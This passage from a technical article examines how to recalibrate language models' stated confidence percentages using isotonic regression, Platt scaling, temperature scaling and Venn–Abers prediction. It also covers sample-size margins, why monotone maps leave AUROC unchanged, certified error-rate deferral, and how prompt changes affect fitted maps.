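The map can also give overconfident outputs at its ends. If every answer in the top block was right, the output is exactly 100%, and one later mistake there makes the log loss infinite. A block of only five answers can easily be all correct by chance. *Beyond ECE* (2026) examined this problem with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. By the paper's measure, isotonic regression left risky confidence scores on 11 of 15 datasets, compared with 3 for Platt scaling. Limiting the outputs to a range such as 2 to 98% keeps the log loss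 finite.

### Why the fit looks better than it is

On the 200 answers used to fit it, the isotonic map has an ECE of 0.009 when answers are grouped by stated confidence. All of this error comes from the two merged values, where the map is 3 points too low at 80% and 2 points too high at 90%. When answers are grouped by the map's output instead, the ECE is exactly zero, as it is for a lookup table. Platt scaling had an ECE of 0.035 on the same answers, but this is no reason to prefer the step function.

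Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how misleading it can be to test a map on the data used to fit it. They recalibrated Laya, a small classifier that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each, on 1,065 synthetic questions labeled by a language model. They fitted separate maps for four groups of questions and averaged the groups' ECEs. Isotonic regression had an average ECE of 0.000 on its fitting data and 0.108 on questions left out of the fit. Temperature scaling had 0.074 on the fitting data and 0.073 on the left-out questions. The 0.108 was partly due to an unlucky split of the questions, but the average over ten splits was 0.074, still far from zero.

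### Values missing from the calibration set

The model will eventually write a percentage that never appeared in the calibration set, such as 60%, which lies between 50% and 80% in the example. Khan and Misri's published code uses the next block up, so 60% becomes 57%. A straight line between the two known points gives 39%, and the Platt curve gives 42%. The straight line is more reasonable than the step, which would treat 51% the same as 90%. The usual choice below the lowest known value or above the highest is to repeat the end value, so a stated 20% becomes 30%.

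Shrinkage handles both missing and rare values. It combines the observed accuracy at a stated value with the output s of a smooth curve:

g = (k + m · s) / (n + m),

where k of the n answers at that value were right and m is the weight of the curve, counted in answers. With m = 20 and the Platt curve, the ten answers at 50% get 36%, between their observed 30% and the curve's 38%. The answers at 80% and 90% both get 57%, and those at 95% and 100% barely move from their observed accuracy. For a missing value, n is zero and the formula returns the curve.

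If the true accuracies typically differ from the curve by τ, a sensible m is about p(1 − p)/τ². Near 70% accuracy, this gives 21 for differences of 10 percentage points and 84 for 5.

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea across topics. Its method groups similar questions and fits a logistic curve to each group, but pulls the curves of small groups toward the average curve. It then bins the results. On MMLU questions answered by Mistral, this gave an average error within groups of 0.149, compared with 0.197 for binning each group separately.

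### Venn–Abers prediction

*Venn–Abers prediction* is a variant of isotonic regression that returns two probabilities for each new answer. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, describe the procedure. The program adds the new answer to the calibration set as if it were wrong, fits isotonic regression and reads off the output p₀. It then repeats this as if the answer were right, which gives p₁. Whichever assumption is true, the matching output is calibrated, provided that the new answer comes from the same source as the graded ones. A user who needs one number can take

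p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

In the example, a new answer at 95% gives a p₀ of 42/61, or 69%, and a p₁ of 43/61, or 70%. The interval is much wider for a confidence value missing from the graded answers. If a new answer at 60% counts as wrong, it merges with the block for 50%, and p₀ is 3/11, or 27%. If it counts as right, it merges with the blocks for 80% and 90%, and p₁ is 41/71, or 58%. The single number is 44%, close to the Platt curve's 42%.

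The interval shows how far one more answer could move the map, not how far the map may be from the truth. For a new answer stated at 50% confidence, it runs only from 27 to 36%, although ten graded answers provide very little information about the accuracy there.

Giovannotti and Gammerman tested the method on the token scores of Llama 2 7B, using about 2,500 yes-or-no questions for fitting and 10,156 for testing. It consistently had a lower ECE than temperature scaling. They did not compare it with ordinary isotonic regression, which might have done as well with so much data.

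### How precise an observed accuracy is

For n answers at one stated value with an observed accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a stated confidence of 90%, 22 of 40 answers were correct. That is an accuracy of 55% with a margin of 15 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 70%. The approximation is poor for 3 correct answers out of 10, where the exact Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 7 to 65%.

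Turning the formula around gives the number of answers needed for a margin h:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/h².

When accuracy is near 70%, a margin of 10 points takes about 80 answers with the same stated value, and a margin of 5 points takes about 320. If the model gives that value in 30% of its answers, as it does with 95% in the example, collecting 320 of them takes about 1,070 graded answers in total. If it gives the value in 5% of its answers, the total is 6,400.

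These margins hold for one value at a time. Manggala and colleagues prove a stricter bound that covers every bin at once. With N graded answers, b of them in each bin and a failure chance of α, all the bins are accurate to within

ε = √( ln(2N/(bα)) / (2(b − 1)) ).

For N = 1,000, they recommend about 300 answers per bin to get within 10 points. Their suggested starting minimum of 50 per bin guarantees only that the result is within about 26 points at α = 0.05. The proof also assumes that no two confidences are equal, which is false when stated percentages cluster on a few values.

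Strong guarantees therefore take many graded answers. *Provable Limits* used Clopper–Pearson bounds on 200 graded answers to look for a confidence cut-off above which at most 10% of answers would be wrong. It found no such cut-off for any combination of model and question set, even though Qwen2.5-14B got only 8% of the ARC test questions wrong. The bound had to allow for chance in the 200 answers and for the many cut-offs tried.

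### One, two or many fitted numbers

A map with more fitted numbers can match more shapes, but chance affects it more. A rough calculation shows this trade-off for the example's mix of percentages. It treats chance errors as normally distributed and gives the average distance, in percentage points, between a map's outputs and the true accuracies. In the rows marked "smooth", the true accuracies lie on the fitted Platt curve. In the rows marked "irregular", they equal the accuracies observed in the example, including the dip at 90%.

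| Graded answers | True pattern | Temperature (1 number) | Platt (2 numbers) | Table (5 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Smooth | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 50 | Irregular | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 200 | Smooth | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 200 | Irregular | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | Smooth | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | Irregular | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

With 50 graded answers, temperature scaling performs slightly better than the other methods, even though its curve has the wrong shape. With 200, the table is still no better than the curves, even when accuracy really does dip at 90% confidence. The table is clearly better only with 1,000 answers and an irregular pattern. Isotonic regression would do somewhat better than the table in the smooth case, because the true accuracies rise with confidence. A table would need more data for a model that writes 20 different percentages than for this one, which writes five.

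Measured learning curves show the same order, although they come from other kinds of confidence score. Khan and Misri varied the number of graded questions per group and recorded when ECE on other questions fell below 65% of its original value. Temperature scaling needed 10 questions per group, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 questions per group and reached an ECE of 0.046 with 320, while temperature scaling levelled off at 0.078. Laya's probabilities vary continuously, which gave the step functions many more places to put a step than heaped percentages would. Isotonic regression may therefore need fewer answers with stated confidence than it did here.

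Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, used isotonic regression and temperature scaling to recalibrate Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities on mathematics problems. They found that 50 graded answers already helped considerably. The hardest set, where the model was right 35% of the time, needed fewer graded answers than two easier sets, where it was right about 82% of the time. They explain that a small sample of easy questions contains few confident mistakes, and overconfidence is hard to estimate without them.

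As a remedy, Ma and colleagues suggest including more wrong answers among the calibration examples. This saves little labour, because someone has to grade an answer to learn that it is wrong. It also makes every estimated accuracy too low unless the fit gives the extra wrong answers less weight, so grading more answers is simpler.

### Choosing a map

The number of graded answers at each common percentage matters more than the total. Temperature scaling is the best choice only with about 50 answers or fewer and accuracy well above 50%. Otherwise, Platt scaling remains the default up to several hundred answers. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, chose Platt scaling because they consider histogram binning and isotonic regression prone to overfitting at the usual size of software benchmarks. A set with few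 wrong answers is effectively smaller than its total suggests. For example, if a model is right 97% of the time, 200 graded answers contain only about six mistakes.

A table or isotonic regression is worth trying when each common value has at least 80 answers, preferably 300, and the data show a pattern that the Platt curve misses. In the example, the curve gives 61% for a stated 90%. The observed 55% is 6 points lower, which is well within the 15-point margin. Even with 200 answers at that value, the margin would be 7 points, so the same gap would not justify a more flexible map.

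If some stated values fall clearly off the Platt curve, isotonic regression suits cases where accuracy rises unevenly with stated confidence. A real dip in accuracy needs a table shrunk toward the Platt curve, because isotonic regression would flatten the dip. Confidence phrases need a table either way, with a minimum number of uses for each entry.

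## What the maps gain on new questions, and what they cannot change

In tests on held-out questions from the same source, a fitted map usually removes most of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It does little or nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a short proof explains why.

### Eleven small models

The most detailed of these tests is in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, by Jianru Shen. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. They answered each question with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. For each of the 22 combinations of model and question set, Shen fitted three maps on 200 graded answers and tested them on the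 remaining 1,271 ARC or 617 TruthfulQA questions.

Shen first had to shuffle the answer options in TruthfulQA. In the version used, the correct option was A in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. After the shuffle, that strategy scored 24.8%. A map fitted on the unshuffled questions would partly have measured each model's bias toward the letter A.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | ECE, no map | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
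|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Llama3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ARC | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
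| Average of 11 models | ARC | 64.4% | 0.266 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average of 11 models | TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 0.420 | 0.135 | 0.071 | 0.063 |

The paper's results are slightly less favourable than Shen's claim that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case and always beat temperature scaling. Qwen2.5-14B was already well calibrated on ARC, and all three maps made its calibration there slightly worse. Temperature scaling also had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations, though always by less than two points.

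Its large failures all have the same cause. In eight combinations the model's accuracy was below 50% and the fitted temperature ran into its upper limit of 100, since temperature scaling cannot move a percentage across 50%. The proof given earlier sets a minimum for the ECE that remains. In five of the eight cases the measured ECE was within a percentage point of that minimum, and in the other three it was 1.5 to 3 points higher. (The paper's abstract puts all eight within one point.)

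Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in 12 combinations and a higher one in seven, but the average difference was only half a point. Chance variation in a calibration set of 200 answers has a larger effect. A map that exactly reproduces the overall accuracy of those answers will still miss the accuracy on the test questions by an average of about 2.5 points on ARC and 3 on TruthfulQA. ECE can't be smaller than this difference, so chance may account for more than half of the error that Platt scaling left on ARC and a little less than half on TruthfulQA.

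### Larger models and larger calibration sets

Tian and colleagues report ECE before and after temperature scaling for ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The figures below are averages over the five models, with one-turn prompts.

| Question set | Guesses | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 2 | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
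| SciQ | 1 | 0.220 | 0.076 |
| SciQ | 2 | 0.153 | 0.042 |
| SciQ | 4 | 0.085 | 0.052 |
| TruthfulQA | 1 | 0.382 | 0.167 |
| TruthfulQA | 2 | 0.365 | 0.087 |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 0.256 | 0.123 |

With one guess, scaling lowered ECE for every model on SciQ and TruthfulQA, where the percentages were far too high. On TriviaQA, it raised ECE for three of the five models: from 0.024 to 0.038 for GPT-4, which had the best-calibrated raw percentages there, from 0.068 to 0.076 for ChatGPT, and from 0.049 to 0.059 for Claude 1.

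This can happen because the program chose the temperature that minimised log loss, which may not also minimise ECE, and because it fitted that temperature on only about 200 answers. When the raw error is two or three points, a map fitted on 200 answers can easily add more error than it removes. Keeping the raw percentages is a sensible precaution unless the map also lowers log loss on answers left out of the fit.

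Chance should matter little when a calibration set has thousands of answers. Zhao and colleagues fitted four maps on half of each question set and tested them on the other half, mainly as a comparison for their own changes to the models' internals. PopQA and MMLU have about 14,000 questions each, and NQOpen, a set of questions from Google searches, has 3,610.

| Model | Question set | No map | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram binning |
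|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Platt scaling did well in all four cases. Temperature scaling again stopped near its limit on PopQA and NQOpen. Qwen answered about 20% of NQOpen questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 50% would leave an ECE of 0.30.

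The figures for the two step functions are hard to believe. With about 7,000 graded answers in ten bins, chance would typically move an average bin's accuracy by about two points. Yet histogram binning made Llama's percentages on MMLU worse, with an ECE of 0.232. A fault in how the program assigned percentages to bins seems more likely than a weakness of the method, and isotonic regression may have had a similar fault. The table therefore supports Platt scaling well, but it is weak evidence against the other methods.

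Isotonic regression did much better in a study with a different target. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked three models how likely they were to solve a question, without showing them an answer. The target was the model's success rate μ on that question, estimated from 100 attempts. The error is the mean of (c − μ)², where c is the stated confidence. This is lower than the ordinary Brier score by the average of μ(1 − μ), the part that comes from luck in a single attempt. Stating 50% for a question that the model solves half the time scores 0 on this measure and 0.25 on the ordinary one.

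| Model | Mean squared error, no map | Mean squared error, isotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.184 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.238 | 0.099 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.085 | 0.053 |

These are averages over seven question sets covering facts, mathematics and exams. The map, fitted on separate training questions, lowered the error in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and question set. The exception was gpt-oss-20b on the MATH problems, where the error rose from 0.019 to 0.022. The raw numbers there were already good, as they were for GPT-4 on TriviaQA.

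The largest gains came on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where Qwen3-8B's error fell from 0.467 to 0.027. Small models probably get very few of these questions right, so a map can score well by lowering nearly every percentage to a few per cent. This helps users who believed the old percentages, but it does not help them find the few right answers.

### Why a rising curve leaves the ranking unchanged

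Suppose g is a strictly monotone map, so that a higher stated confidence always gets a higher output. Take any right answer with stated confidence p and any wrong answer with stated confidence q. Then

g(p) > g(q) exactly when p > q, and g(p) = g(q) exactly when p = q.

AUROC depends on how many of these pairs have higher confidence for the right answer and how many have equal confidence for both. The map changes neither count, so AUROC stays the same. This holds for temperature scaling at any temperature and for Platt scaling with a positive slope.

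The same argument applies to the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. Many systems let the model answer alone when its confidence reaches a cut-off and pass the rest to a person. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the model answers alone, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Shen proves that a strictly monotone map does not change the available combinations of coverage and risk.

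1. Choose any cut-off τ on the corrected scale. The system keeps the answers with g(c) ≥ τ.
2. Let c* be the lowest stated confidence among the answers it keeps. Because g is rising, every answer with a stated confidence of c* or more also passes the cut-off.
3. The system therefore keeps exactly the answers with c ≥ c*, which it could also have selected with a cut-off of c* on the raw scale.
4. In the other direction, any raw cut-off c* selects the same answers as the corrected cut-off g(c*).

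The 200-answer example from the sections on fitting has five possible cut-offs, and Platt scaling only gives them new names.

| Lowest stated confidence kept | The same cut-off after Platt scaling | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 30% | 20.0% |
| 95% | 68% | 60% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 61% | 80% | 30.0% |
| 80% | 53% | 95% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% | 33.5% |

A user who accepts a risk of 25% can let the model answer 60% of the questions, with or without the map. The risk can't go below 20%, because one in five of the answers stated at 100% confidence is wrong and a strictly monotone map gives all of those answers the same new value.

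This matters most for models whose percentages rank answers badly. In Shen's study, AUROC averaged 0.54 on ARC and 0.53 on TruthfulQA, and the highest value for any combination was 0.655. Platt scaling changed none of these values.

### What merging does to the ranking

Isotonic regression can merge two stated values, though it never reverses their order, so the proof does not apply to it. In the 200-answer example, it merges 80% and 90%. This affects only pairs with one answer at 80% and the other at 90%.

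The 133 right answers and 67 wrong ones form 8,911 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. At 90%, 22 answers are right and 18 wrong, and at 80%, 18 are right and 12 wrong. Before the merge, the right answer has the higher percentage in 22 × 12 = 264 of the affected pairs and the lower one in 18 × 18 = 324. After it, all 588 pairs are ties and count half each, so they add 294 to the total instead of 264. The total rises from 5,720.5 to 5,750.5, and AUROC, which is the total divided by 8,911, rises from 0.642 to 0.645.

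A merge can raise AUROC on the answers used for fitting but never lower it, because the algorithm merges neighbours only when their accuracies are equal or out of order. On new answers, merging 80% and 90% raises AUROC only if true accuracy is lower at 90% than at 80%. If the true accuracies were those on the Platt curve, 53% at 80% and 61% at 90%, the merge would lower AUROC by about 0.005.

The merge also removes the 90% cut-off, which gave 80% coverage and 30% risk. A user who accepts a risk of 30% must then use the 95% cut-off, where the model answers only 60% of the questions. Shen chose Platt scaling over isotonic regression for this reason.

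*Pinocchio* reports a larger rise in AUROC on 1,953 held-out answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. Isotonic regression raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.610 to 0.644. Nearly all of the gain came from Qwen3.5, which went from 0.569 to 0.659, while the two GPT models gained less than 0.01 each. If one rising map was used for all of Qwen3.5's answers, the model's accuracy must have fallen as its stated confidence rose over a large part of the scale. That can happen when, for instance, a program records a missing percentage as a low one. Plotting accuracy against stated confidence would reveal such a problem, and repairing the data is better than hiding the problem with isotonic regression.

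### How a constant gets a perfect score

The easiest way to calibrate the 200 answers is to replace every stated percentage with 66.5%. Since 66.5% of the answers are correct, the ECE is zero. The AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of answers is tied.

The Brier score exposes the constant. Zhao and colleagues note that this score penalises both miscalibration and a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, and simple algebra gives the size of each part. Let a_k be the accuracy of the n_k answers stated at c_k, and let A be the accuracy of all n answers. Within one group, the mean of (c_k − y)² is (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

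Brier = Σ (n_k/n)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(a_k − A)² + A(1 − A).

The first sum is the *calibration* term, which is zero for a calibrated model. The second is the *resolution*, which measures how much accuracy varies from one stated value to another. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last term depends only on the model's accuracy.

| 200-answer example | Calibration | Resolution | A(1 − A) | Brier score |
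|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.223 | 0.270 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.223 | 0.209 |
| 66.5% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

A strictly monotone map gives each group a new percentage but keeps the groups the same, so it can change only the calibration term. The best score it could reach here is 0.223 − 0.016 = 0.207, and Platt scaling comes very close. But the constant achieves about three quarters of that improvement without using the stated percentages.

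The real answers in *Pinocchio* show the same thing. The paper is mainly about a separate model, trained on graded answers, that reads a question and a reply and estimates the probability that the reply is correct. The last row is calculated from the 52.3% accuracy of the test answers.

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no map | 0.299 | 0.326 | 0.610 |
| Stated, Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.232 | 0.610 |
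| Stated, isotonic regression | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.644 |
| Length of the reply | 0.028 | 0.237 | 0.566 |
| The separately trained model | 0.107 | 0.164 | 0.863 |
| 52.3% for every answer | 0 | 0.249 | 0.5 |

The trained model has the worst ECE of these apart from the raw percentages, and reply length has a better ECE than Platt-scaled confidence. But the trained model is far ahead on both the Brier score and AUROC. Platt scaling cut the Brier score of stated confidence by 0.094, while using the constant instead would have cut it by 0.077.

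Stated confidence also looks better on ECE than on the Brier score in the comparison by Tian and colleagues. After temperature scaling, a single stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but a lower Brier score in only ten. Four of the five exceptions were on TriviaQA, where agreement had the better Brier score for every model except ChatGPT.

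Better ranking requires information that the stated percentage doesn't contain. It can come from other replies to the same question, from a second model that reads the answer, or from further training of the model itself. A map can then correct the level of the new score. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) fine-tuned models to give better confidence estimates and found that adding a map such as Platt scaling often improved the results further. They tested this on token probabilities, but the method doesn't depend on where the score comes from.

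### Certifying an error rate

Even when the ranking is weak, a user may want a guarantee that the model's unsupervised answers are wrong no more than, say, 20% of the time. The number of mistakes above a confidence cut-off in the calibration set may be low by luck, so Shen allows for this with a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval.

1. List the m different stated confidences in the calibration set. Each is a candidate cut-off.
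2. For each candidate, count the n answers at or above it and the k wrong ones among them.
3. Find the error rate U at which k or fewer mistakes in n answers would have a probability of only δ/m. Shen uses δ = 0.05.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off for which U is within the permitted error rate. If there is none, pass every question to a person.

In symbols, U solves

Σ (n choose j) · U^j · (1 − U)^(n − j) = δ/m,

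where the sum runs over j from 0 to k. If the true error rate were above U, a count as low as k would be very unlikely.

Dividing by m corrects for choosing among several cut-offs. A single cut-off, fixed in advance, has at most a 5% chance of passing when it should fail. With 20 candidates, there are 20 chances for this error. Limiting each candidate's chance to 0.05/20, or 0.25%, keeps the chance that any of them wrongly passes at or below 5%.

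This makes the test strict. Suppose the user wants an error rate of at most 10% and would like the model to answer everything. To pass on 200 graded answers, the model can make at most 12 mistakes (6%) with one cut-off fixed in advance, or eight (4%) with 20 candidate cut-offs. If the user's limit is 20%, the model can make at most 24 mistakes (12%) with 20 candidates.

At a limit of 20%, the procedure certified three of the 22 combinations.

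| Model and question set | Error rate on all test questions | Coverage at the certified cut-off | Risk on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

All three stayed well within the limit on the test questions. But on ARC the certificate mostly reflects the models' accuracy, since almost every answer passed the cut-off. Stated confidence made a substantial difference only on TruthfulQA, where the larger Qwen model made too many mistakes overall and the cut-off selected the 43.6% of questions on which it was more reliable.

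No combination passed at a limit of 10%. Qwen2.5-14B has an error rate of about 8% on ARC, so it should make about 16 mistakes in 200 answers, twice the number allowed with 20 candidates. By a rough calculation, a model with that error rate would need around 2,000 graded answers for an even chance of passing.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Gemma3-12B got only 10.8% of the ARC test questions wrong, fewer than Qwen2.5-7B, but it received no certificate at 20%, probably because of an unlucky calibration set. Shen calls refusal a feature because it returns the decision to a person when the evidence is thin. That is reasonable where mistakes do serious harm, but grading more answers is the better response where they do little harm.

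The certificate does not need a calibration map. A strictly monotone map leaves the candidate sets of answers unchanged, so the procedure selects the same answers from the raw percentages as from the mapped ones. For the same reason, Shen can use one set of 200 answers both to fit the Platt curve and to choose the cut-off. Reusing the answers this way with isotonic regression would break the guarantee, because the grades determine which values the map merges. The guarantee also requires that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.

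### Where the corrected number is useful

A corrected percentage can help decide whether an answer is worth checking. Suppose a check by a person costs $1 and always finds a mistake, while an unnoticed mistake costs $4. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, checking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × $4 is more than $1, or when p is below 75%. For the 200 answers in the example, this rule gives three different total costs.

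| Percentages used | Answers checked | Unnoticed mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 10 | 60 | $250 |
| 66.5% for every answer | 200 | 0 | $200 |
| After Platt scaling | 140 | 12 | $188 |

A user who relies on the stated percentages trusts far too many answers. With the constant, the user checks every answer, and with the Platt map, the user saves a further $12 by not checking those stated at 100%. The user could have chosen the same cut-off for the raw percentages by looking at the graded answers, but would have had to look at them again whenever the costs changed. With corrected percentages, the user can calculate the new cut-off from the new costs.

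In Shen's test of Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, the certified cut-off was 70.2% on the corrected scale. The map lowered a stated 100% to 94%, so the system accepted that answer. On a legal question about domestic violence, the map lowered the model's stated 90% to 69.6%, so the system passed the question to a person. The model's answer was wrong. Anyone reviewing the decision can see that the stated 90% fell below the cut-off once corrected.

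Corrected percentages also add up. If a batch of answers has corrected values that average 70%, about 30% of them should be wrong, and a manager can plan the checking accordingly. (A constant would do as well for a typical batch, but not for one with an unusual share of low percentages.)

Using a separate map for each model can even improve a ranking when answers come from several models. If one model is right 60% of the time when it states 95%, and another is right 90% of the time when it states 85%, ranking by the raw numbers puts the less reliable answer first. Separate maps can correct this because each keeps the order within its own model but not between models. The proof above covers only answers that pass through the same map.

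Some decisions depend on the level of the percentage in a way that no ranking can replace. Suppose a system can make several attempts at each question and has a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, such as a test for a computer program. If the model solves a question with probability μ per attempt, then after k attempts one more adds

μ(1 − μ)^k

to the chance of success. With k = 1, this is 0.09 for a question that the model solves 90% of the time, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 10%. Extra attempts should therefore go first to the questions in the middle, and an ordering from most to least confident doesn't show where the middle is. Yang and colleagues distributed attempts this way on 500 mathematics problems. With gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence in each question as the estimate of μ, the system solved more problems than it did when every problem got the same number of attempts.

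## When the prompt changes

A calibration map describes a model's replies to one particular prompt. If somebody rewrites the prompt, a stated 95% may go with a different accuracy, even though the model and the questions are the same. For prompt A, the ideal map is

g_A(c) = P(correct | the model states c in reply to prompt A).

A recalibration map fitted under prompt A also works under prompt B if, at every percentage the model states under B, its accuracy is the same as it was under A. The model can state some percentages more often under B, as long as accuracy at each one stays the same. But if it answers the same questions equally well under B and states lower percentages, accuracy at some of those percentages must have risen, and the old map is too low there.

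A new map can correct a general rise or fall in the percentages, but if the new prompt changes how the answers rank by percentage, no increasing map can restore the original ranking.

| Change | Level of the percentages | Ranking of the answers | Values the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same format | Usually moves a little | Changes somewhat | Mostly the same few |
| More guesses | Falls | Changes slightly, for better or worse | More low ones |
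| New response scale | Depends on how the user converts the numbers | Uncertain | Changes most |
| New order of answer, reasoning and confidence | Often similar, though accuracy can change greatly | Can change greatly | Can shrink to a single value |

### From one guess to four

For ChatGPT on SciQ, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.234 when the prompt asked for one guess and 0.065 when it asked for four. They did not test whether a correction fitted to replies from one prompt works on replies from the other, but their figures allow a rough inference. If both errors are pure overconfidence, the average stated percentage is 23.4 points above accuracy with one guess and 6.5 points above it with four. A correction fitted to the one-guess replies would then lower the percentages by about 23 points. Applied to the four-guess replies, it would leave them about 17 points below accuracy, a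 larger error than the original 6.5 points.

The opposite mistake does less damage. A correction of 6.5 points leaves the confidence stated in the one-guess replies about 17 points too high, but that is better than no correction.

The size of the overcorrection depends on the recalibration curve, because real maps don't subtract a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy is 65% with both prompts and that every answer has the average confidence, which is 88.4% with the one-guess prompt and 71.5% with the four-guess prompt. Temperature scaling needs a T of about 3.3 to bring 88.4% down to 65%. The same T turns 71.5% into 57%, which is 8 points too low. An offset on the log-odds with a slope of 1 turns 71.5% into 38%, which is 27 points too low. A Platt curve with a slope between those of the two maps would give a result between 38% and 57%.

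### Rewording the request

Changing the wording alone seems to matter less, though most of the evidence doesn't show whether an existing map would still work. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 in two slightly different ways on 100 queries. The two sets of numbers had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. But correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift. If the second wording had lowered every number by 0.1, the correlation would have been 1, and the old map would still have been wrong. A correlation of 0.84 also leaves room for some reordering, since a straight-line conversion from one set to the other would explain only about 71% of the variance.

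Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose a more direct measure. They put each question to a model with several equivalent prompts, keep the replies that give the same answer as the default prompt, and compute

robustness = 1 − (average standard deviation of the confidence across prompts).

Most of the ten confidence methods in the study scored high for robustness. However, the lowest possible score is 0.5, because the score is 1 minus the standard deviation, and the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5. In the study's simulation, an estimator that picked 0 or 1 at random, with odds set by the difficulty of the question, scored 0.72 on a companion measure with the same formula. With two prompts, a score of 0.95 corresponds to an average difference of 10 points. Those differences partly cancel out if they are random, but if one wording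 always gives the higher number, the old recalibration map may be wrong by a similar amount on every answer.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen tested a reworded prompt on Gemma3-1B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, using graded answers to TruthfulQA questions. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points, and median confidence stayed at 90 to 95%, although the models answered only 27 to 78% of the questions correctly. Recalibration again brought ECE down to 0.09 or less.

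This shows that recalibration works with either wording, but probably not that a map fitted with one wording works with the other. Shen does not say whether the maps were refitted when the wording changed, but the fitted temperature for Gemma3-1B "again diverges" to its upper limit, which implies a new fit.

The ranking may have changed too. With the original prompt, the three AUROCs on TruthfulQA were 0.489, 0.519 and 0.629. With the new one, all three were between 0.54 and 0.58, so the two smaller models' AUROCs rose by at least 0.02 and Qwen's fell by at least about 0.05. With 617 test questions, chance could explain changes of that size.

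If Shen had carried the old maps over, the four-point change in accuracy would have done little damage by itself, but a change in the percentage the model states most often could have done more. In the 200-answer example, the Platt map turns 95% into 68% and 90% into 61%. If a new wording leads the model to write 90 where it used to write 95, the corrected value falls by 7 points even though the answers are the same.

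Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, compared three prompt wordings on eight small open models acting as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and rated the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. A fourth version put the other model's answer before the reference. Temperature scaling lowered the average Brier score by 0.13 to 0.17 in all four versions, but here too Afrin and Shihab apparently refitted the maps for each version.

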